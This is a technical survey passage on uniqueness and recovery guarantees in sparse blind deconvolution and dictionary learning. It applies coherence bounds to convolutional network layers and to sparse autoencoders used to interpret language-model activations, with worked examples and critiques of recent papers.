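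Choudhary and Mitra (2015) show in *Fundamental Limits of Blind Deconvolution Part II* that sparsity does not always help identify the filter and code. In their example, the signal has eight 1s, on every second sample. It can be written either as four copies of a filter with two spikes four samples apart, or as two copies of a filter with four spikes two samples apart. The factor 1 + t² moves from the code in the first description to the filter in the second, just as 1 + t does in the example with [1, 1] and [1, 2, 1].

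They prove that such pairs exist for every pattern of zeros that excludes the first two and last two entries. But they also calculate that the ambiguous family has a lower dimension than the set of all pairs with that pattern, so a randomly chosen pair almost surely lies outside it. Positive results about random codes therefore remain possible.

*Geometry and Symmetry in Short-and-Sparse Deconvolution* proves one for a single filter of length n and a single long signal. Each position of the code has a non-zero with probability θ, and its value comes from a normal distribution. The number of copies that start in a window of n samples may be up to roughly

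1 / (√μ + 1/√n),

apart from constants and logarithms, where μ is the coherence between shifts of the filter. For n = 10,000 this is about 100 copies if μ is close to zero and about 10 for a random filter. If copies are so rare that many stand alone, one can simply cut the filter out of the recording, so the theorem is about the harder case of overlapping copies.

The algorithm has three steps.

1. Take a window of n samples from the data and add n − 1 zeros on each side. The window contains pieces of only a few copies. A single correction step roughly restores the parts that the cut removed, which leaves a mixture of a few shifts of the true filter.
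2. Adjust this candidate filter, keeping it at unit length, to lower a cost that combines the misfit with a penalty on the code. Near such mixtures, every local minimum lies close to a single shift of the filter, up to sign. An even mixture of two shifts is never a minimum, because the cost falls towards either one.
3. Alternate between refitting the code and refitting the filter, halving the penalty each time and leaving the coefficients already in the support unpenalised.

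With high probability, the result is the true filter and the true code to any desired accuracy, up to sign and shift.

The padding in the first step matters. *On the Global Geometry of Sphere-Constrained Sparse Blind Deconvolution* (2019) finds that if the candidate is only as long as the filter, there are also local minima near truncated shifts. For example, [2, 1, 0] is a truncated shift of [1, 2, 1] in a three-sample window. With two extra samples on each side, every shift that overlaps the original window fits completely.

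Unit length is also a deliberate choice. If the filter's entries must instead be non-negative and sum to one, as seems natural in image deblurring, the spike is always among the best solutions. For example, a copy of [1, 2, 1]/4 with coefficient 4 gives the same signal as spikes with coefficients 1, 2, 1, and both codes have an absolute sum of 4. When copies of opposite sign overlap, they partly cancel, so the spikes have a smaller sum.

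The theorem requires μ to be below a constant divided by log² N, where N is the length of the signal. The filter [1, 2, 1], with μ = 2/3, is far from meeting this condition, and the paper lists highly coherent filters among its most important limitations. *Short-and-Sparse Deconvolution* (2019) points out that many applications try to sharpen blurred data, where the filter is smooth. For these it recommends minimising the full objective directly with several heuristics, but this approach has no comparable guarantee.

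### One filter and many signals

The problem is easier with many separate recordings of the same filter. The filter can then be as long as the signals and need not be incoherent, but it must be invertible, meaning that its Fourier transform has no zeros. As before, [1, 2, 1] is invertible on eleven samples but not on ten.

If the filter is invertible, an inverse filter turns every signal back into its sparse code, so one can search for the filter whose outputs are sparsest. Li and Bresler (2018), in *Multichannel Sparse Blind Deconvolution on the Sphere*, measure sparsity by the sum of fourth powers, which is large when a fixed amount of energy sits in few entries. For example, (1, 0) and (1/√2, 1/√2) have the same energy, but their fourth-power sums are 1 and ½. They first rescale the frequencies of the data so that the unknown filter acts almost like a rotation.

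For random codes whose nonzero values are 1 and −1 and whose density θ is below one third, they prove that every local minimum of their objective, the negative of this sum, is close to the inverse filter, up to sign and shift. Gradient descent with small random perturbations reaches such a minimum in polynomial time from any starting point. The limit is one third because, at that density, the fourth moment of the code is three times the square of its variance, as for Gaussian noise, so on average the objective takes the same value for every candidate filter.

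The number of signals this theorem requires grows at least as fast as κ⁸N⁸, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest magnitude of the filter's Fourier transform. For the filter [1, 2, 1] on eleven samples, κ is about 49, so the requirement exceeds 10²¹ signals, ignoring constant factors. In Li and Bresler's experiments, the number needed grew only roughly in proportion to N.

*A Nonconvex Approach for Exact and Efficient Multichannel Sparse Blind Deconvolution* (Qu, Li and Zhu, 2019) replaces the fourth powers with a smoothed absolute value. Plain gradient descent from a random start then comes close to the filter with probability at least one half, and a second stage converges to it exactly. The required number of signals falls to about κ⁸N⁵, and the paper's experiments suggest that a power of log N might be enough. *Manifold Gradient Descent Solves Multi-Channel Sparse Blind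 Deconvolution Provably and Efficiently* (Shi and Chi, 2019) proves a similar result for random starts, using another smooth measure of sparsity.

Cutting one long recording into pieces does not turn it into this problem, because filter copies that straddle a cut leave fragments at the ends of two pieces, so the pieces are not circular convolutions.

### Several filters

With more than one filter, each signal has fewer samples than its code has coefficients, so no filter can undo the mixture. In *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019) therefore search directly for an atom by looking for the unit vector whose inner products with the data have the largest sum of fourth powers. If the atoms are incoherent, this vector lies close to one of them, because it then has a large inner product with that atom and small ones with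 the rest. The search starts from a randomly chosen signal, which is already a mixture of a few atoms.

The authors describe their theorem as the first provable guarantee for learning convolutional dictionaries. It promises less than the results for one filter:

- Each run finds only one filter, up to shift and sign.
- The error is small but does not shrink to zero.
- The number of filters must be below a constant, and the coherence of the rescaled dictionary below 1/40.
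- For random filters, the density θ can be at most about M^(−2/3), where M is the total number of atoms.

In an experiment, repeated runs approximately recovered all three random filters from 10,000 signals of 64 samples with θ = 0.1. The theorem does not cover this case, because with 192 atoms the density limit is about 0.03, before constants, and three filters can have a coherence below 1/40 only if they are more than a thousand samples long.

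The remaining error in the filters also affects the code, because a pursuit that uses slightly wrong filters is subject to model error as well as noise.

### How varied the codes must be

Several papers from 2026 replace the assumption of random codes with conditions on how varied the codes must be. *BLISS* (Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose state at each moment is a fixed linear function of the previous state plus a few sparse inputs. This describes a drum that keeps ringing after each stroke better than a fixed-length filter does. The paper proves that the system can be recovered exactly, and its inputs up to order and scale, from a single recording of the full state. The result requires that there be no more inputs than state variables.

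Their main condition is that mixing the inputs must not make them too sparse. If each input's history is scaled so that its absolute values add up to one, then the absolute values of any weighted combination of the histories must add up to at least the square root of the sum of the squared weights, with equality only when a single weight is non-zero. Two inputs that never act together satisfy this inequality because their absolute values add, but two that always act together with the same strength do not, because subtracting one from the other gives zero. The inequality must also hold after adding any linear function of the state to the combination.

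Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply dictionary learning to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sparse combination of learned directions. They ask only whether independent training runs would agree, since nobody can check a true code for real activations. As in Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, the conditions concern only supports that actually occur:

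- For the union of any two such supports, the dictionary must nearly preserve the energy of the code.
- For any two atoms, two random codes must have some chance of sharing only the first atom.
- They must also have some chance of using one atom each while sharing none at all.

If the reconstruction is also accurate, the atoms and codes are nearly unique, up to order and sign. Nelson and colleagues also prove that agreement on the dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the codes. For some dictionaries, every encoder (the part of the autoencoder that computes the code) can be replaced by another that reproduces the data equally well with different supports.

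*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops the assumption that a sparse code generated the data. It derives properties that any optimal dictionary must have, even when there is no true dictionary to find.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, instead ask when a trained classifier's activations contain a sparse code. They assume a few hidden variables z underlie each input, and that the labels depend on z only through a smaller set of linear measurements A\*z. Let r be the number of independent directions in which z affects the labels. If the activations have at least r dimensions, every network that minimises the training loss has activations Az, plus a part that its final layer ignores. A and A\* map the same vectors to zero, so they have the same Spark. If z has at most k non-zeros and this Spark is above 2k, the activations determine z.

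With fewer than r dimensions, the best activations are generally a nonlinear function of z, and the argument fails. In a test with r = 8, a nonlinear network matched the label probabilities better than a linear one at two, four and six dimensions. At eight and ten dimensions, both networks matched the probabilities almost perfectly.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the global minimum. It also lets us recover z only if we already know A. Finding A from the activations is again a dictionary learning problem, and solving it requires the supports of z to be varied enough.

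## What the results allow one to say about learned features

An image network learns its filters from data, and some of its units respond reliably to wheels, fur or text. A ReLU layer performs one step of thresholding, which finds the true support under known conditions, and a sparse enough code is unique. These results alone do not show that the activations of a trained network are the one true code of its input, or that every active unit marks a component that is really there.

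The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The input follows the model, so it is a sum of a few filter copies plus a small error.
2. The weights of the network are the filters that generated the input, up to order, sign and shift.
3. The code has few enough non-zeros per stripe for the coherence of these filters.
4. The forward pass returns this code.

Anyone with the weights can test the third premise by counting non-zeros and computing inner products between filters. They can test the fourth by running basis pursuit with the same filters and comparing the support of its solution with that of the activations.

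The first premise is harder to test. An exact code is weak evidence, because 64 filters of 3 by 3 colour pixels normally span every possible patch and so give every image an exact, dense code. A code below the limit of ½(1 + 1/μ) would be much better evidence, because almost no signal has one, but it would be unique only relative to those filters. No test on the network establishes the second premise, because a classifier is trained to predict labels and its objective doesn't compare DΓ with the input.

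### One layer by hand

The first layer of VGG-16, a well-known image network, has 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colour channels. Each filter is a vector of 27 numbers, so the limit on unit vectors from the uniqueness section gives

μ ≥ √((64/27 − 1)/63) ≈ 0.1475,

whatever values training chose. The threshold is then at most ½(1 + 6.78) = 3.89. A stripe covers 5 by 5 positions with 64 filters each, which is 1,600 coefficients, and at most three of them may be non-zero.

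If there are three non-zeros per 25 positions and each covers nine pixels, then on average about 1.08 filter copies cover a pixel. The image would have to be almost a mosaic of 3 by 3 tiles, each a scaled copy of one of 64 patterns, and photographs do not have this structure.

The forward pass also cannot produce such a code in flat regions of an image or along straight vertical edges. With stride 1 and one bias per filter, a convolutional layer gives equal outputs for equal inputs. In a flat region, each filter is therefore active at all 25 positions of a stripe or at none. Along a straight vertical edge, the outputs are equal within each column, so the number of non-zeros is a multiple of five. In both cases, the stripe has either no non-zeros or more than three.

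Real filters probably have a much higher coherence than 0.1475. Edge detectors are common in first layers, and a standard one has the rows [1, 0, −1], [2, 0, −2] and [1, 0, −1]. Shifting it by one pixel along the edge gives an inner product of 2/3 with the original, because its non-zero columns are multiples of the earlier filter [1, 2, 1]. Having just one such filter in the dictionary lowers the limit to a single non-zero among the 1,600.

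The guarantee can allow more non-zero coefficients in deeper layers. For a layer that turns 64 channels into 128 with 3 by 3 filters, the same argument on a 5 by 5 grid that wraps around at the edges gives a coherence of at least 0.018, so the guarantee could cover codes with up to 28 non-zero coefficients out of 3,200. ReLU with no bias would leave about 1,600 non-zero if the responses were symmetric around zero.

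### How low an architecture lets coherence go

Murdock and Lucey (2020), in *Dataless Model Selection with the Deep Frame Potential*, use coherence to compare architectures without trained weights. They stack the layers into one large dictionary. For two layers, they combine the equations X = D₁Γ₁ and 0 = −Γ₁ + D₂Γ₂ into a single system whose signal is X followed by zeros and whose code is Γ₁ followed by Γ₂.

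The deep frame potential is the average squared inner product over pairs of different atoms in this dictionary that the architecture allows to overlap. Like the average in the proof of the coherence floor, it is a lower bound on μ². Murdock and Lucey minimise it over all weights, so the minimum depends only on the architecture. Networks with skip connections reach lower values with the same number of parameters. Across many designs, the minimum correlated with the error on held-out CIFAR-10 images. *Reframing Neural Networks* (2021) extends the comparison to larger data sets, including ImageNet.

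This shows how incoherent the weights could be, but premise 3 is about the weights that training found. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does compute the stacked coherence of its own model, and finds that skip connections lower it.

Stacking can also weaken the guarantee. In the double-stroke example, the layer-by-layer theorem covers the signal but the stacked theorem does not. Γ₁ has two non-zeros and Γ₂ has one, so the stacked code has three. The identity block halves the inner products between first-layer atoms, from 2/3 to 1/3, but atoms of different layers now overlap, with an inner product of size ½. The stacked dictionary therefore has μ = ½ and a limit of 1.5, which the stacked code exceeds because its second-layer atom overlaps both first-layer atoms.

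### Superposition

The same condition also comes up in research on language models, mostly without convolution. For each word, a layer of a language model produces a vector of a few thousand numbers. The superposition hypothesis is that this vector represents many more features than it has dimensions, as a sparse sum of overlapping directions. If so, the directions are the columns of a dictionary with no shifted copies, and the classical theorem applies to the total number of non-zeros in the code.

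The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which two non-negative features f₁ and f₂ are stored in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. If at most one is non-zero at a time, ReLU(h) gives f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives f₂. When the features are independent and have equal variance, a linear readout of f₁ explains at most half its variance. The two directions, 1 and −1, are opposites, like the filters d and −d in the section on layers, so the coherence theorem does not apply, although ReLU separates the features.

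The survey also reports that a single linear readout needs a width that grows nearly like k² to work for every combination of k non-zero features, while sparse optimisation can succeed with a width that grows like k, up to a logarithm. Coherence theorems cannot improve on the first rate, because μ cannot fall much below 1/√width when there are many more features than dimensions.

For a dictionary of 4,096 features and codes with 64 non-zeros, the condition μ < 1/127 requires a width of at least 3,267, so the features would be in hardly any superposition.

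### Choosing a better inner product

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ambiguity in the activations. Multiplying them all by an invertible matrix A, and having the next part of the network undo the multiplication, leaves the outputs the same but can change the angles between directions, so the ordinary inner product has no special status.

The codes do not change either, because DΓ = X holds exactly when ADΓ = AX does. One can therefore choose any A that makes the atoms less coherent, and a uniqueness guarantee for the new atoms also holds for the original ones. Hu and colleagues replace the inner product xᵀy with xᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹y.

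The filter [1, 2, 1]/√6 on ten samples shows how much this can help. DDᵀ is invertible only on the nine-dimensional space of signals that the dictionary can build, which is enough. In the new inner product, each atom has squared length 0.9, and any two atoms have inner product 0.1 or −0.1. After rescaling to unit length, the coherence is 1/9 instead of 2/3, and the classical limit rises from 1.25 to ½(1 + 9) = 5. The theorem now covers every code with up to four non-zeros, the same limit the Spark gives. On a circle of any even length N, the limit is N/2, which matches the exact limit for BP found earlier.

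The rescaling is necessary because the proofs of Hu and colleagues assume atoms of unit length. Without it, μ would be 0.1, which is below 1/(2·5 − 1), so the condition μ < 1/(2K − 1) would seem to allow K = 5 non-zeros, even though the constant signal has two codes with that many. When there are more atoms than dimensions, the average squared length before rescaling is the number of dimensions divided by the number of atoms. For a dictionary with 96 times as many atoms as dimensions, that is about 0.01, so almost any such dictionary would meet the condition without rescaling.

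This inner product has two drawbacks for convolutional codes. Copies that share no samples now overlap slightly, so the stripe theorem no longer applies and nonzeros must again be counted over the whole signal. Changing the inner product also amplifies noise at frequencies the filter suppresses, by a factor of up to 6.4 on ten samples and about 620 on a hundred.

Hu and colleagues do not know the dictionary when they choose the inner product, so they estimate the inner product from 100,000 activations k, as the inverse of the average of kkᵀ. This estimate matches (DDᵀ)⁻¹, up to scale, if the coefficients of different features are uncorrelated and all have the same average energy. They report that unrelated activations, which had been far from perpendicular in many language models, become nearly perpendicular under this inner product. Most of that improvement would appear even if the activations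 were not made of atoms, because any inner product estimated this way removes a direction that all the activations share.

### What a threshold encoder can recover

A sparse autoencoder computes its code in one step. An encoder matrix multiplies the activation, a nonlinearity sets most results to zero, and a decoder matrix D rebuilds the activation. Hu and colleagues prove that an encoder with a suitable threshold can separate active from inactive atoms when

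δ_min > μ(2K − 1)δ_max,

where δ_min and δ_max are the smallest and largest non-zero coefficients and K is the number of non-zeros. Solved for K, this is the noiseless condition for the forward pass from the section on layers.

The stated conclusion is exact reconstruction, but the proof shows only that the recovered support is correct. For example, suppose a signal consists of two copies of [1, 2, 1]/√6 at positions 0 and 2, each with coefficient 1. With the rescaled inner product, the encoder's response is 8/9 at both positions and 2/9 in absolute value everywhere else. A threshold of ½ finds the correct support, which no threshold could do with the ordinary inner product. The values left after thresholding are 8/9 instead of 1, the same kind of error as in the forward pass.

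Faint copies are harder to locate from the responses alone. If two copies sit at positions 0 and 4 with coefficients 1 and s, the response to the fainter copy exceeds the responses at unused positions only when s is above ¼. OMP, however, finds both copies for every s above zero.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find others. Some evidence suggests that training comes close to the suitable ones. Hu and colleagues initialised the encoder and decoder independently and did not tie their weights, yet after training the two were related roughly as the theorem prescribes.

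### Measured overlap and sparsity

Hu and colleagues turn the condition μ < 1/(2K − 1) into a score called stability. For each share q, they find K_q and μ_q such that a share q of the inputs use at most K_q atoms and a share q of the pairs of atoms overlap by at most μ_q. The stability q* is the largest q for which μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1). They measure reconstruction by R², the share of the activations' variance that the code explains.

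On Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, individual neurons had a perfect R² and a stability of 0.5 percent. Released sparse autoencoders scored 48.8 percent on R² and 68.2 percent on stability. Those autoencoders were trained on general text, and the test used the names of people, places and other entities. The group's own autoencoders reached 99.9 percent on both.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu et al.) repeats the comparison on four language models and two image generators, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and FLUX.2-klein-9B. An autoencoder with separate learned thresholds for positive and negative responses did best in all eight combinations of model and data, with an average stability above 98 percent and an R² between 85 and 97 percent.

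A stability near 100 percent is still weaker than the theorem's condition, which fails if even one pair of atoms overlaps too strongly. The Gemma2-2B dictionary has about 221,000 atoms, so at the reported 99.78 percent, an atom can overlap too strongly with nearly 490 others on average, and 0.22 percent of the inputs can have too many non-zeros.

For the autoencoders that keep exactly the 50 largest responses, we can work out what the score means. K is 50 at every q, so stability is simply the share of pairs that overlap by less than 1/99. Random directions would score almost as well:

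| Model | Dimensions | Measured stability | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 2,304 | 39% | 37% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3,584 | 49% | 45% |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 3,840 | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 51% | 48% |

The last column treats inner products of random unit vectors as normally distributed with variance 1/dimensions. The match suggests that the measurements do use rescaled atoms, but unused atoms may also contribute to it. On Gemma2-2B, only 16 percent of these autoencoders' atoms ever fired, and the score is defined over pairs drawn from all atoms, including those that never fired.

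No choice of directions could make these autoencoders pass the test in full. With 221,000 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0207, so the theorem covers at most 24 non-zeros, even if every pair overlaps equally. If the directions were random, the closest pair would have an inner product of about 0.14, and the limit would be four non-zeros.

Stability therefore largely reflects how few atoms each input uses. On Gemma2-2B, keeping 20 responses instead of 50 raised stability from 39 to 85 percent, while R² fell from 89 to 80 percent.

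### How many atoms for how much data

A dictionary with one atom for each training input reconstructs every training input exactly from a code with a single non-zero, and that code is unique as long as no two atoms coincide. Murdock and Lucey describe this extreme as nearest-neighbour classification, in which each code just identifies a stored example.

Some of the dictionaries have nearly as many atoms as there are examples, or more. In their main comparison on language models with continuous text, Hu and colleagues trained autoencoders with 215,000 to 221,000 atoms on about 300,000 activations each. For a later test with 123,000 entries from HowNet, a database of word meanings, the dictionaries had between 143,000 and 147,000 atoms. High scores at such sizes do not show that the atoms are components of the network.

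*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* tests a range of dictionary sizes on one layer of Gemma2-2B. Reconstruction was good only when the dictionary exceeded a critical size, which depended on the amount of data. Hu and colleagues attribute this to larger datasets containing more atoms. That is plausible for rare names and topics, but memorisation would produce the same pattern. Finding a dictionary size at which new data no longer require new atoms would help distinguish the two explanations.

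Their evidence against pure memorisation is that the atoms have recognisable meanings. They sampled ten atoms from each autoencoder and up to ten inputs that activated each atom. Each atom's score was the largest share of its sampled inputs that fitted one concept. Across 40 combinations of data, model and autoencoder, this score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with stability. However, an atom that fires on only one input automatically scores 1, and sparser codes tend to have more such atoms.

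The HowNet test compared atoms with the basic units of meaning that HowNet uses to label its entries, such as "capital" or "bacteria". Only about one percent of these units matched a single atom well. The best combination for a unit contained 54 to 62 atoms on average, from all layers of the model. So even when a dictionary scores almost perfectly on both tests, one active atom usually corresponds to only part of a human concept.

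The tests on image generators come closest to the convolutional model. They use the same dictionary at all 64 positions of an 8 by 8 grid, which is equivalent to a convolutional dictionary with filters one position long. Atoms at different positions never overlap, so a stripe is the code of a single position and the classical theorem applies to each position separately. A pattern that extends over several positions needs an atom at each one. Longer filters could describe it with fewer non-zeros, but their shifted copies would overlap, and the difficulties with smooth filters would return.

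### Guarantees without small coherence

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) obtains uniqueness by restricting where the decoder may be non-zero. Each column can be non-zero at only d coordinates, chosen at random before training. If every small set of columns covers many different coordinates, the columns in such a set cannot cancel one another.

Any s ≤ 2k columns must together touch at least (1 − ε)sd coordinates. Let β be √d times the size of the largest entry in any column, so that β = 1 when all non-zero entries have the same size. If 2β²ε < 1, no two codes with k non-zeros produce the same activation. OMP recovers the code under the stronger condition β²ε(2k + 1) < 1, but this requires the spreading only for sets of up to k + 1 columns.

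The main experiment used the small language model Pythia-70M, with 4,096 columns, 512 coordinates and 64 non-zeros. For these sizes, the ordinary coherence limit is at most 12 non-zeros. The uniqueness condition requires 128 columns to touch at least (1 − ε) · 128d of the 512 coordinates. Since ε must be below ½, this is possible only if d is at most 7.

The OMP condition cannot hold for any d. It requires ε < 1/129, but at least two columns must share a coordinate, which makes ε at least 1/(2d), so d would have to be at least 65. In that case, 65 columns would have to touch more than 4,000 different coordinates, which is more than there are. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorems as motivation for the design and does not claim that they guarantee the experimental results.

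The design still worked well. On Qwen2.5-3B with d = 7, the decoder had 293 times fewer learned parameters than a full decoder. The autoencoder scored 84 percent as high as the full one on how well the language model still predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

### One step against a full pursuit

*Reframing Neural Networks* shows that, on an image, a single thresholding step activates many more atoms than full optimisation, which keeps only a few. The single step also activated too many atoms in the earlier example with overlapping copies of [1, 2, 1]. Networks that ran the optimisation for several rounds classified images about as accurately as ordinary networks. Equal accuracy is therefore compatible with very different sets of active units, and is not evidence for or against premise 4.

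In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that the usual encoder in a sparse autoencoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, cannot always recover the sparse code even when a full pursuit can. They found that more elaborate encoders recovered codes better. This is consistent with Mendoza-Smith's comparison, in which OMP improved the reconstruction more than any other decoding algorithm tested on the trained dictionaries.

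Hu and colleagues reply that the encoder fails because it lacks a threshold, not because of its shape. Their theorem supports this when the coefficients are similar in size and the atoms barely overlap. It does not help with the faint copy above, where s is below ¼ and the threshold was already applied to the best inner product. Both results can be right, because O'Neill and colleagues require an encoder to handle every sparse code, while the reply covers only a restricted set.

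### Different runs, different features

Uniqueness of the code for a given dictionary would matter less if training always found the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether it does in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same activations and changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30 percent of the features were shared between runs of an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders with a penalty on absolute values were more consistent between runs than those that keep a fixed number of responses. Hu and colleagues' stability scores give the same ordering, although they measure overlap within one dictionary.

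An autoencoder's size also affects which features it learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) compared small and large autoencoders for the same model. The large ones contained features that the small ones had missed, and many features in the large ones were combinations of simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientist, Germany and famous person.

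This can happen even when every uniqueness test succeeds. Suppose the data consist of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and the network represents each as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, with all four directions perpendicular and of unit length. One dictionary contains these four directions. Its coherence is 0, and every input uses two atoms, with the absolute values of their coefficients summing to 2. Another dictionary has one atom for each of the four combinations. Its coherence is ½, which guarantees uniqueness for codes with fewer than 1.5 atoms, and every input uses a single atom with coefficient √2.

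Both dictionaries have four atoms, reproduce the data exactly and give every input a unique code. The penalty on absolute values is lower for the combinations (√2 rather than 2), although the network in this example built its representation from colours and shapes. If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, the four combined atoms could no longer reproduce the data. The theorems on dictionary learning require this kind of variety.

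Neither agreement between the encoder and decoder within one run, which Hu and colleagues report, nor high scores on standard evaluations can show whether separate runs agree. In a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such evaluations. According to the survey, a claim that the network uses a feature needs a different kind of evidence, which comes from intervening on the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.
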